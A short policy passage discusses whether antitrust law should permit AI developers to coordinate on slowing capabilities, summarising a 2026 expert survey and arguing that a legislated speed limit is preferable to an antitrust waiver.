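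In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety to justify standards that reduced competition. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. That expert also argued that agencies and courts shouldn't weigh safety against lost competition, partly because of a 1978 Supreme Court decision about professional engineers.

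Some of this disagreement comes from treating all safety cooperation alike. Developers probably don't need a waiver to publish findings or fund research together, and guidance could reassure cautious company lawyers. A binding agreement on speed is much harder to fit within existing law. A legal speed limit on every developer looks safer than a waiver for such an agreement, because it would bind companies that refused to join and wouldn't let the largest competitors set the terms. Congress would have to pass that limit, and until then developers can cooperate most easily on measures that don't restrict how fast each of them develops AI.
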